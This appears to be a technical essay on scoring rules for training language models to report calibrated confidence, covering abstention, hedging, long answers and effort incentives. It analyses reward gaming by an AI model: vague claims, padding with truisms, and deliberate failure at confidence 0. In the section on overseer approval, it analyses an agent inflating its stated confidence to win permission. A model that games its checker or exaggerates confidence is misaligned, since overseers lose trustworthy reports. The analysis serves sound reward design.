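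A developer can tell caution from lost ability by having the model trained to abstain answer every question, then comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on the binary reward. If it has only become more cautious, it will score about the same. A lower score means it has lost ability, which lowering the threshold for answering after training won't restore.

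## Hedging by vague claims, several answers or shaded confidence

Besides answering or abstaining, an unsure model can hedge in three ways. Suppose a question asks what year someone was born, and the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.5, each of the other nine years in that decade 0.05, and all remaining years together 0.05. The model can make a broader claim such as "the 1910s", list several years, or shade its confidence, for example by writing 0.8 next to a claim it is 95 percent sure of.

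Of these three hedges, a proper scoring rule deters only shaded confidence. Under RLCR's reward, a model that is 95 percent sure of a claim earns 0.90 on average by stating 0.95 and 0.88 by stating 0.8. This assumes that the model maximizes its average reward. A forecaster who also disliked variable scores would still shade its confidence toward the report that scores the same whether the answer is right or wrong. That report is 0.5 under the Brier score alone and 0 under RLCR. Reinforcement learning optimizes average reward, so this should matter little in training. However, when reports are noisy, a rule with asymmetric penalties can also lower the best confidence to aim for.

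### Choosing which claim to make

Because the model writes the claim, it also chooses what the checker marks. Under RLCR, an answer with success probability $p$ and honest confidence earns $p^2$ on average. If the checker accepts any true statement, the possible answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Success probability | Binary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "1911, 1912 or 1913" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
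| "The 1910s" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "The twentieth century" | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The vaguest answer receives the most reward under both schemes, and the model reports its confidence in that answer honestly. The calibration term makes the problem worse. "The 1910s" receives 1.9 times the reward of "1912" under the binary reward and 3.6 times under RLCR. Damani and colleagues proved that the RLCR reward favors the answer most likely to be right, which is useful when the candidate answers are equally precise but favors vagueness here.

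An exact-match checker prevents hedging by vague claims because it marks "the 1910s" wrong when the reference answer is 1912, even though a correct decade is the reader's second-best option. Free text usually has no single string to match, so the checker has to judge both whether an answer is true and how informative it is.

One way to do this is to multiply the whole reward by a value $v$ for the claim's precision, with $v = 1$ for an exact year. If $v$ depends only on the claim, the best confidence to state is still $p$. But a suitable $v$ depends on the scoring rule. The model should prefer "1912" to the decade if the decade's $v$ is below 0.53 under the binary reward, or below 0.28 under RLCR. If a developer set the decade's $v$ at 0.4 under the binary reward and then added the Brier term, the best answer would change from the year to the decade.

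Another way to deter vagueness is to fix the events in advance, for example by requiring a probability for every year. A proper rule then penalizes vague answers. If the model's actual probability for 1912 is 0.5 but it spreads 0.95 evenly over the decade, its expected logarithmic score falls by 0.54. This works for dates and multiple-choice questions but not for essays, because no one can list the possible answers beforehand.

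Sometimes the reader needs a vaguer answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain answers as less specific ones. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, this made answers more accurate but less detailed. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) does the same for uncertain information in long texts, with a threshold that controls how much detail to give up. It also criticizes evaluations in which graders are told to prefer specific answers, whether or not the model could be sure of them.

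*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to match the detail of their answers to their confidence, using questions about dates and places. It builds training answers for each model from the agreement among that model's sampled responses and from its ability to recognize answers at different levels of detail. All the models it evaluated learned to adjust their precision. Its metric gives credit for correct information, subtracts for errors and treats abstention separately, so adding detail can earn credit but risks a penalty. The paper uses supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't show how a model would respond to this metric as a reward.

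### Confidence for each statement in a long answer

In a long answer, the model also chooses how many statements to make. Suppose it could write three statements, with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5 of being correct. If the reward is the average of their RLCR scores, the expected reward is 0.65 with all three statements and 0.86 without the last, so the model should leave out the uncertain one. If the reward is the sum, the expected rewards are 1.96 and 1.71, so the model should keep it. But with a sum, each added truism also raises the reward by almost one point, so the model does best by padding its answer with truisms.

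*LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to state a confidence for each statement in a long answer. A fact-checking model rates every statement, and a logarithmic reward compares that rating with the stated confidence. By itself, this reward would also favor safe statements. With calibrated confidence, the expected logarithmic score is −0.69 for a claim that has a 0.5 probability of being true and −0.20 for one at 0.95. *LoVeC* therefore combines the logarithmic reward with separate rewards for informativeness and format.

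The model's confidence and the fact-checker's verdict both run from 0 to 10, so the fact-checker can rate a statement as partly true. The logarithmic reward is highest when the confidence equals the average verdict the model expects, which can differ from the probability that the statement is entirely true.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a similar repair in an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which rewards factual accuracy in long answers and adds terms for detail and relevance to avoid overly short responses. Basing the reward only on the final answer, as Wu and colleagues do, suits a mathematics problem but not a biography. To show whether any of these methods has worked, an evaluation has to report the amount of correct detail as well as the calibration error, because a model that writes three safe sentences can have a lower error than one that writes twenty useful ones.

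Measuring that detail is difficult when a model is trained to maximize the measurement. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, test whether text metrics penalize lost information and resist attempts to raise the score without adding information. For example, they delete every other sentence or compress a text to a tenth of its length. One of their manipulations hedges claims, changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit".

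Across peer review, summarization and question answering, language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were susceptible to manipulation. Metrics based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, were more robust. The reason is a theorem that rewriting an answer without new knowledge can't increase the information it shares with an independent reference. For example, "the 1910s" follows from "1912", so it can't carry more information about the true date. But the theorem applies to exact mutual information, which a metric can only estimate. A model in training might find errors in the estimate that Xu and colleagues' fixed set of rewrites doesn't reveal.

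### Rewarding a set of answers

Listing several answers is a way to game the checker if it counts the whole list as one claim. If each answer has its own confidence, the list tells the reader more than a single answer would. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to write $K$ different answers in one response, each with a confidence. If $a_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is its stated confidence, the reward is

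$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-a_i)^2.$$

With $K = 1$ this is RLCR. For any list, the best confidence for each answer is the probability that it is correct, because each squared error depends on only one confidence. If a question has one right answer, the best list is the $K$ most likely answers. Because $K$ is fixed, the model cannot collect more reward by naming every year in the decade.

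The reward adds up the correct answers but averages the calibration errors. With $K = 3$, an answer with success probability $p_i$ therefore contributes $(2p_i + p_i^2)/3$ on average. Raising that probability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.07, compared with 0.01 under ordinary RLCR, so the model has a much stronger incentive to look for a third answer that is plausible but unlikely.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and sets of three. DDXPlus is a collection of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as right, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. The third dataset was a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. For comparison, the single-answer RLCR model answered each question three separate times:

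| Dataset and training | Right answers per set | Accuracy of first answer | ECE of first answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, single answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP, single answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
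| MBPP, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The three-answer models found more right answers on every dataset, mainly because the single-answer models often repeated answers. The three-answer models also used less than half as many tokens to produce a set of answers. For someone who wants only one answer, though, the single-answer model uses fewer tokens. One of its responses averaged about 460 tokens on DDXPlus and 170 on MBPP, fewer than a full set from the three-answer model.

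The clearest drawback is that the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell by 12 points. The reward gives the same credit for a right answer in any position, so it doesn't encourage the model to work out which answer is best or to put it first. But on MBPP, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 21 points. Part of that gain came from the prompt, since the untrained model already reached 37 percent when asked for three programs.

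Calibration improved on MBPP and got worse on HotpotQA. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* attributes the HotpotQA result to the model's strong tendency to make its three confidences add up to 1. Only 27 percent of the sets contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. The reward penalizes this error, but the model didn't try enough lower totals during training to correct it.

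### When a confident report also wins approval

So far, the stated confidence has affected only the score. An overseer might also require an AI agent to report high confidence before acting. If training rewards the agent both for accurate confidence and for gaining permission, it has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze this conflict. Let $h(q)$ be the probability that the overseer approves an agent with stated confidence $q$, and let $\rho$ be the value of approval relative to one unit of the score. The agent chooses $q$ to maximize

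$$\rho\,h(q) - \text{penalty}(q,p).$$

Where $h$ is smooth, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = p + \frac{\rho\,h'(q)}{G''(q)},$$

where $G''$ is again the curvature of the expected-score curve. Near the truth, the miscalibration penalty is almost flat, so a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing. The gain in approval is proportional to the exaggeration, so the best report lies above $p$ wherever approval rises with confidence. This is true of every strictly proper rule with positive curvature. A more sharply curved rule reduces the exaggeration but can't remove it.

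If approval rises linearly with reported confidence, every report under the Brier rule shifts by the same amount, except those that reach 1. With $h(q) = q$ and $\rho = 0.09$, the shift is 0.045, which a reader can subtract. But a linear approval rule often approves weak agents and rejects strong ones. Lovén and Tarkoma credit earlier work by Boutilier and others with identifying the basic conflict, and prove that the overseer's best approval rule is never linear. An overseer who uses confidence well therefore necessarily creates the incentive to distort it.

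Their solution is a sharp bar placed higher than the overseer's real standard. Suppose approval benefits the overseer only if the success probability is at least 0.4, the score is the Brier rule and $\rho$ is 0.09. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.3 to be approved, because $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The overseer should therefore set the bar at 0.7:

| Success probability | Correct decision | Report and decision with the bar at 0.4 | Report and decision with the bar at 0.7 |
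|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Reject | 0.4, approved | 0.2, rejected |
| 0.5 | Approve | 0.5, approved | 0.7, approved |
| 0.8 | Approve | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved |

The higher bar makes every decision correct, but agents with success probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7 all inflate their reports to 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma called sharp thresholds "the calibration-preserving design" in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, which the current version contradicts. The inflated reports do no harm if the overseer uses them only for approval, but they would mislead a doctor who read them as probabilities.

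The bar can be gradual. In this example, the probability of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at a confidence of 0.55 to one at 0.7. The rise must be steep enough, but a rule that is slightly too gradual causes only a very small loss. A rule needs a corner or a jump to get every decision right, though one with a slightly rounded corner can come arbitrarily close.

The right position for the bar depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule with the same numbers, the bar would be at about 0.61. The scoring rule also determines whether a large reward for approval can make a suitable bar impossible. Under the Brier rule, no sharp bar works in this example once $\rho$ exceeds 0.36, because even agents below the standard would then gain by claiming certainty. Under the logarithmic rule, a suitable bar always exists because the expected penalty for falsely claiming certainty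 is unlimited.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows its success probability exactly and picks the best report from the whole scale. The overseer commits to the rule in advance and knows $\rho$. There is one decision with two possible outcomes, and the agent receives a score even if the overseer rejects its plan. In practice, the overseer may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked.

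### Evidence from language models

In a companion paper, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive without training a model. They sampled up to 32 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. For each question, a program then selected the response with the highest Brier score plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The researchers computed confidence from token probabilities because the model's written confidences were too uniform to be useful. In an earlier run, 93 percent of the selected responses stated 1.0 and the rest stated 0.95.

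With no bonus, choosing among 32 responses halved the mean Brier score, where lower is better. With the largest bonus, the score was 41 percent higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's usual accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66 percent of the confidences selected with bonuses fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 percent without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern.

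These results confirm that the bonus changes which responses win, which follows almost directly from the selection formula. They don't show that a model would learn to exaggerate, because no model's weights changed. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier rule and with symmetric random variation in the reports, training should push an honest model's reports upward if approval rises smoothly. If approval instead depends on passing a sharp threshold, a small exaggeration that stays below it lowers the expected score without gaining approval. Training that starts from honest reports may therefore never reach the larger exaggerations that would increase the total reward.

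That possibility weakens the case for the raised bar, which works only if agents exaggerate as predicted. If training left the agents in the example honest, a bar of 0.4 would be right, and a bar of 0.7 would wrongly reject every agent between 0.4 and 0.7. An overseer would have to measure how much a trained model exaggerates before choosing the bar. A developer who controls the training can avoid the conflict by leaving approval out of the reward for confidence, or by taking the confidence from a separate model that is not rewarded when the overseer approves.

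## Rules designed to make a forecaster work

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but an honest forecaster may still know very little. Economists have therefore studied which proper rule gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather information before reporting. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, came to the problem through peer grading, in which students grade each other's homework and the teacher grades their reviews. Standard scoring rules had failed to make the students read carefully.

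In the simplest version, a forecaster starts with a prior belief $\mu$ that some event will happen. The forecaster can report straight away, or first make an effort to learn something and report an updated belief $p$. The designer chooses the scoring rule in advance and doesn't see whether the forecaster did the work. Every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without such a limit the problem would be trivial, because doubling all the scores would double the incentive.

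### The value of learning

Let $G(p)$ again be the expected score of a truthful report at belief $p$. A forecaster who skips the work expects $G(\mu)$. One who does the work expects the average of $G(p)$ over the beliefs that the work might lead to. The difference is the value of learning:

$$\text{value of learning} = \mathbb{E}[G(p)] - G(\mu).$$

The forecaster does the work if the expected gain in score from learning outweighs the effort. The possible later beliefs must average to the current belief $\mu$, since a forecaster who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. Under a proper rule, the expected score of an honest report is a convex function of belief, so the expected gain from learning is never negative. It is zero if the function is linear over the whole range of possible later beliefs.

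Suppose the forecaster's prior is 0.5 and the work moves the belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The quadratic rule here is the Brier score plus 1, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The expected score is 0.75 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9 or 0.1, so doing the work raises it by 0.16.

A cruder rule gives a score of 1 if the forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is $\max(p,1-p)$, a V-shaped curve with its kink at 0.5. The forecaster expects 0.5 without the work and 0.9 with it, so the work raises the expected score by 0.40.

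The logarithmic rule's scores have no lower limit, so they need adjusting before the rule can be compared with others. If the designer clips reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, learning raises the expected score by about 0.08. Clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 instead lowers this gain to 0.05. Penalties for confident mistakes take up most of the range, leaving little to reward a move from 0.5 to 0.9.

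| Rule | Belief moves to 0.6 or 0.4 | To 0.9 or 0.1 | To 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped, kink at 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Spherical | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The gap is widest for weak evidence. Under the quadratic rule, the value of learning equals the variance of the later belief, so a move of 0.1 is worth 0.01. Under the V-shaped rule in this example, the value equals the average distance the belief moves, so the same move is worth 0.1.

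### Why the kink belongs at the prior

Consider again the users who each act on the forecast only if it reaches a personal threshold. News helps a user only if it can change what that user does. It doesn't help a user with a threshold of 0.95 if the belief can only be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, because that user won't act in any of those cases. News helps most when the user's threshold equals the prior, because any news then decides whether that user acts. The quadratic rule spreads its weight evenly over all users, while the V-shaped rule puts the same total weight entirely on the user who benefits most.

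Li and colleagues prove that this is the best any bounded proper rule can do when the designer knows the prior. For any such rule, two straight lines can join the points on its curve at beliefs of 0, $\mu$ and 1. A convex curve never rises above the line joining two of its points, so the new V-shaped curve is at least as high as the original everywhere and equal to it at the prior. Switching to the new rule therefore cannot lower $\mathbb{E}[G(p)]$ and leaves $G(\mu)$ unchanged, so the value of learning cannot fall. The lines are also no steeper at the ends than the original curve, so the new scores still fit between 0 and 1.

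Making the V as steep as the limits allow gives a value of learning of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(p-\mu,\,0)]}{\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)}.$$

When the prior isn't 0.5, the best rule works like a bet at fair odds. For a prior of 0.8, one version pays 0.25 if the forecaster reports 0.8 or more and the event happens, and 1 if the forecaster reports less than 0.8 and it doesn't. An uninformed forecaster expects 0.2 from either bet. If the work would move the belief to 0.95 two times in three and to 0.5 otherwise, an informed forecaster expects 0.325, so the work adds 0.125 to the expected payment. The same work adds 0.045 under the quadratic rule. It adds nothing under a V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5, because neither result would move the belief below 0.5.

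The designer needs to know the prior, but not how informative the work is or what it costs the forecaster. The cost of the work doesn't affect the choice because the rule with the largest value of learning motivates the forecaster to work at the highest cost any rule could overcome. Luis Zermeno derived a V-shaped optimal rule in 2011 for a designer who knows the cost and wants to pay as little as possible. In 1989, Kent Osband had found a result favoring the quadratic rule, but Li and colleagues point out that this resulted from how he restricted the set of rules.

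With several questions, concentrating the reward helps again. Suppose a student grades homework on ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a prior of 0.5, and careful reading has an independent 10 percent chance of settling each one. If the student's reward is the average of ten V-shaped scores, careful reading raises the expected reward by 0.05. If the student instead chooses, after reading, a single criterion to be scored on, careful reading raises it by 0.33, because there is a 65 percent chance that the reading settled at least one criterion. Li and colleagues show that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive.

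### What the V-shaped rule gives up

The V-shaped rule rewards a forecaster only for naming the correct side of the kink. With the kink at 0.5, a forecaster who believes 0.9 gets the same score by stating 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. A reader who sees 0.6 can't tell whether the forecaster is nearly certain or thinks the event is only slightly more likely than not. This doesn't matter for a decision that depends only on whether the probability is above 0.5, such as a bet at even odds, but a doctor who will operate only above 80 percent can't use the report.

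A designer can fix this by mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule. Li and colleagues treat the difference between proper and strictly proper rules as unimportant because this share can be as small as the designer likes. If the quadratic rule supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the score and the V-shaped rule the rest, learning in the first example raises the expected score by $0.40 - 0.24\,\varepsilon$. Stating 0.6 at a belief of 0.9 now lowers the expected score by $0.09\,\varepsilon$.

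| Quadratic share | Value of learning | Cost of stating 0.6 at a belief of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.398 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.376 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.090 |

A 10 percent share reduces the incentive to learn by only 6 percent. Any positive share is enough to get an exact report from a forecaster who maximizes the score perfectly. But the penalty for a vague report shrinks in proportion to the share, and at 1 percent, a forecaster who finds it even slightly tiresome to work out the exact number will not bother. The mixture therefore gives up little of the incentive to learn if the forecaster already has a precise number in mind, and more if the forecaster still has to work it out.

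### When the designer doesn't know the prior

A kink in the wrong place can remove the incentive, as it did for the forecaster with a prior of 0.8. A designer choosing one rule for many forecasters or questions may prefer a curve that bends everywhere.

But no such curve can bend sharply everywhere, because with scores between 0 and 1, the slope of $G$ can rise by at most 2 between a belief of 0 and a belief of 1. If the scale is divided into ten equal intervals, the slope rises by no more than 0.2 in at least one of them. Suppose a forecaster's prior lies in the middle of that interval, and work would move the belief to one end or the other with equal probability. Learning is then worth at most 0.005 to this forecaster, whereas a V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior would have made it worth at least 0.026.

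Li and colleagues use this argument to judge the quadratic rule. If a V-shaped rule fitted to the prior would make learning worth $c$, the quadratic rule makes it worth at least $c^2$. The example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 meets this lower bound exactly, since $0.16 = 0.4^2$. No single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than $32c^2$. The quadratic rule is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, but these bounds do not rule out a rule whose guarantee is up to 32 times as large.

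In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) get more precise results by explicitly modeling what the designer doesn't know. The designer has a list of situations the forecaster might be in and chooses the rule that maximizes the smallest value of learning across the list. If the list has one situation, the best curve is again a V with its kink at the prior. If the list is finite, a computer can find a best curve made of straight pieces.

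The familiar rules appear when the forecaster can keep gathering evidence and each new piece moves the belief only slightly. For small moves, the value of learning is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,G''(\mu)\times\text{variance of the later belief}.$$

A V-shaped curve is straight except at its kink, so at almost every prior it gives no reward for one more small piece of evidence. To reward such evidence at every prior, the designer needs some curvature everywhere, and the best way to distribute it depends on how far evidence tends to move beliefs. If the variance of that movement could be equally small at any belief, constant curvature maximizes the weakest incentive, which gives the quadratic rule.

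When evidence comes from repeated trials, such as flips of a biased coin, a forecaster learns less from each flip if its belief is near 0 or 1, because the result is seldom a surprise. After $n$ flips, starting from complete ignorance of the bias, one more flip changes a belief of $\mu$ with a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)/(n+3)^2$. To keep the incentive the same at every belief, the scoring rule's curvature has to be proportional to $1/(\mu(1-\mu))$, as it is for the logarithmic rule. In Chen and Yu's scaling, one more flip after about a hundred raises the expected score by roughly 0.00007 under the logarithmic rule, whatever the belief. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is 0.00010 at a belief of 0.5 but only 0.000008 at 0.98.

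These results need more qualification than the V-shaped one, because they hold in the limit of very many pieces of evidence and compare each rule only with others whose curves are smooth. Chen and Yu also limit the forecaster's expected score instead of every individual score, which lets them include the logarithmic rule without clipping it. When the expected score of an honest report is limited to between 0 and 1, a move from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 raises that score by 0.80 under the V-shaped rule, 0.64 under the quadratic rule and 0.53 under the logarithmic rule. The order is the same as before, but the V-shaped rule's lead over the quadratic rule shrinks from 150 percent to 25 percent. The gap narrows because the other two rules can now impose harsher penalties. Individual scores run from −1 to 1 under the V-shaped rule and from −3 to 1 under the quadratic rule, while the logarithmic rule has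 no lower limit. The first set of figures is therefore the relevant one for a designer who can't impose large losses.

### When learning takes time

The V-shaped optimum assumes that the forecaster decides only once whether to work. Many forecasters can instead decide at each step whether to continue. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied a coin-flipping version of this problem in a 2021 paper that is also a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Their forecaster pays a fixed cost for each flip and stops when it expects another flip to add less to its reward than the flip costs. For each proper rule, they define an index that measures the average distance between the final forecast and the coin's true bias, and they find the rule with the lowest index. Li and colleagues note that the index applies as the cost of a flip approaches zero, when the forecaster learns the coin's bias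 almost exactly under any rule. They conclude that the choice of rule matters less there than in their own model.

The coin example also shows that a V-shaped rule rewards the first evidence generously but gives almost no reward for refining the forecast after that. Suppose the first eight flips all come up heads, which gives a belief of 0.9 that the next flip will too. With the kink at 0.5, only a long run of tails could change the forecaster's bet, so even unlimited further flips would add only 0.0002 to the expected score. Under the quadratic rule, the next flip alone would add 0.0007, and unlimited flips would add 0.008.

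*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a search with a deadline. In each period, the forecaster can spend effort looking for a particular finding, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. Finding nothing is also informative, so the forecaster's belief gradually shifts as the search continues. A scoring rule that gives the strongest incentive to search at the starting belief may therefore give too little incentive later.

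For example, suppose an analyst starts out 80 percent sure that a company will fail. If it will, each week of work has a 20 percent chance of turning up proof. If it won't, there is nothing to find. As the weeks pass without proof, the company looks safer. The analyst gives one forecast at the end, and two V-shaped rules are on offer:

| | Kink at 0.8 (the prior) | Kink at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correctly predicting failure | 0.25 | 1 |
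| Score for correctly predicting survival | 1 | 1 |
| Weeks of fruitless search at a weekly cost of 0.02 | 9 | 17 |
| Weeks of fruitless search at a weekly cost of 0.03 | 5 | 0 |

With the kink at the prior, the first week of work is worth 0.04, but proof of failure is worth only 0.25, so the analyst gives up early. With the kink at 0.5, proof is worth 1, and the analyst searches nearly twice as long at the lower cost. At the higher cost, the analyst never starts, because predicting failure without searching already earns 0.8 on average. The best kink must be far enough from the prior to keep the analyst searching, but close enough that the analyst starts at all.

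The designer could also change the rewards over time or ask for reports along the way. Li and Libgober identify three cases in which this produces no more effort than one final report under a fixed rule. In the first, the forecaster's belief stays the same while they find nothing. In the second, any finding settles the question, as in the analyst's case. In the third, findings can support only one answer. Richer reporting can help when findings are inconclusive and can support either answer, provided the search is long enough, which requires more than two periods.

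Li and Libgober show that, to keep a forecaster working, the reward for having found nothing should fall over time. If it rose, a forecaster could sit idle and then claim the larger reward, because the designer can't see the effort or the findings. They also find that the best fixed rule may need more than two options, including intermediate ones that give some reward even when the prediction is wrong. The curve then has more than one kink, and the final report reveals somewhat more than which side the forecaster is on.

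### When the forecaster dislikes risk

A human forecaster may care about the spread of possible payments as well as the average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success and is paid up to 100 under a quadratic scoring rule. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50 percent pays 75 in either case, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

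The V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5 avoids this problem because it has only two possible payments, so a more cautious forecaster still prefers the report that gives the better chance of the larger one. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from special treatment of reports of complete certainty, only rules of this two-payment form stay proper at every degree of risk aversion and still make payment depend on the report.

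With a different prior, the bets on the two sides have different prizes, so caution matters again. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.8, an 80 percent chance of 0.25 and a 20 percent chance of 1 have the same average, but a cautious forecaster prefers the first. Liu and Saona correct for this by adjusting the payments for a forecaster with exponential utility, a standard model in which attitudes to risk don't depend on wealth. When payments are measured by the utility they give, an optimal curve still consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior. The payments depend only on the prior and the degree of risk aversion, which the designer has to know.

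Risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to learn. If the work would move a forecaster's probability from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, the two-prize rule makes learning worth 0.25 to a forecaster who is indifferent to risk. Liu and Saona calculate that it is worth 0.263 to a moderately cautious forecaster, because information also makes the payment safer. The value approaches zero for an extremely cautious forecaster, since even an informed one might get nothing.

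A designer who wants exact probabilities but doesn't know how cautious the forecaster is can use the score to set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the quadratic rule, the analyst who believes an event is 75 percent likely would have an 81.25 percent chance of winning by reporting 75 percent and a 75 percent chance by reporting 50 percent. Anyone who wants the prize would therefore report honestly, however cautious they are.

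## Whether effort-maximizing rules carry over to inference computation

The theory of effort-maximizing rules describes a forecaster who can't influence the event, starts from a prior the designer knows, and maximizes the score minus the disutility of each piece of work. A language model in training, by contrast, writes the answer that the checker marks, incurs no disutility from its reasoning tokens, and has a chance of success that varies from question to question. Training also changes the model's behavior directly instead of giving it an incentive to behave that way.

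### Solving and checking

A language model that thinks longer may find a better answer, which raises its probability of success, or it may keep its answer and learn how likely it is to be correct. The economists' value of learning covers only the second case. The calculations in this part and the next extend it to both cases. They are original derivations, not published results.

Let $p$ be the success probability of the answer the model would give now, $p'$ the success probability after more thought, and $\bar p$ the average of $p'$ over everything the thinking might turn up. If $V$ is the value curve, more thought is worth

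$$\mathbb{E}[V(p')]-V(p) = \underbrace{V(\bar p)-V(p)}_{\text{solving}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V(p')]-V(\bar p)}_{\text{checking}}.$$

For the economists' forecaster, $\bar p$ equals $p$ and the solving term is zero. The table compares three rewards. The threshold reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer.

| Effect of more thought | Binary reward | RLCR | Threshold of 0.75 |
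|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Same answer, moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The binary reward gives the same incentive to solve at every level and no incentive to check an answer that the model will give anyway. Checking becomes worthwhile under this reward if it leads to a better answer. Suppose that, after finding a fault, the model can switch to a second answer that has a 0.6 probability of being correct. Checking is then worth 0.25 under the binary reward and 0.34 under RLCR. It is still worth 0.30 under the threshold reward, because a model with that threshold would abstain instead of giving the second answer.

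These columns overstate the threshold reward's advantage because its values span four points, from −3 to 1, while RLCR's span two and the binary reward's span one. Economists compare rules that have the same range. When each reward is divided by its range, a rise in the probability of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected reward by 0.10 under the binary and threshold rewards and by 0.085 under RLCR.

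No proper reward with a range of one can do better than 0.10 there. The slope of the value curve at $p$ is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at a stated confidence of $p$, so it can't exceed the range. The binary reward has this maximum slope everywhere. If the only aim is to make a model find better answers, the binary reward therefore maximizes effort, and the economists' more elaborate rules matter only for checking.

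### From a V-shaped rule to a threshold reward

The V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5 gives a reward of 1 when the reported confidence is on the correct side of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A language model can therefore get a reward of 1 every time by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. When an answer is less than 50% likely to be correct, making it worse raises the expected reward, because the left arm of the V slopes downward.

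A bonus $b$ for right answers can remove this incentive. The expected reward becomes $\max(p,1-p)+bp$, and the left arm is level when $b$ is exactly 1:

$$\max(p,1-p)+p = 1+\max(0,\,2p-1).$$

The last term is the value curve of a threshold reward with $t=0.5$, and the constant 1 doesn't affect behavior. A report below 0.5 now earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, just as "I don't know" would. A report above 0.5 earns 2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest attempt would beat deliberate failure only at success probabilities above two thirds. A bonus larger than 1 adds some ordinary correctness reward, so it also rewards improvement below the kink.

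The same repair works for a kink at any other probability. For a prior of 0.8, the fair-odds bet gives 0.25 for a high report if the answer is right and 1 for a low report if the answer is wrong. With a bonus of 1 for right answers, a low report always gives 1, while a high report gives 1.25 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model should then report high only when its probability of being right is above 0.8.

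The repair weakens the incentive to check. When rewards span a one-point range, the check in the table is worth 0.40 under the V-shaped rule but 0.20 under a threshold reward with its kink at 0.5. The slope of the V can rise from −1 to 1 at the kink, but if the rule must not reward failure, the slope can rise only from 0 to 1. The loss is smaller at a prior of 0.8, where the value of the work in the earlier example falls from 0.125 to 0.10.

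### Token prices and the scale of the reward

The forecaster in the economists' models stops when the burden of more work would outweigh the gain in score. Most rewards for language models don't penalize extra work. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, for example, doesn't depend on length. A model that maximized it perfectly would keep generating reasoning tokens as long as another token raised the expected reward, whether the gain was 0.03 or 0.17. A cap limits the total length but doesn't penalize tokens generated before the model reaches it.

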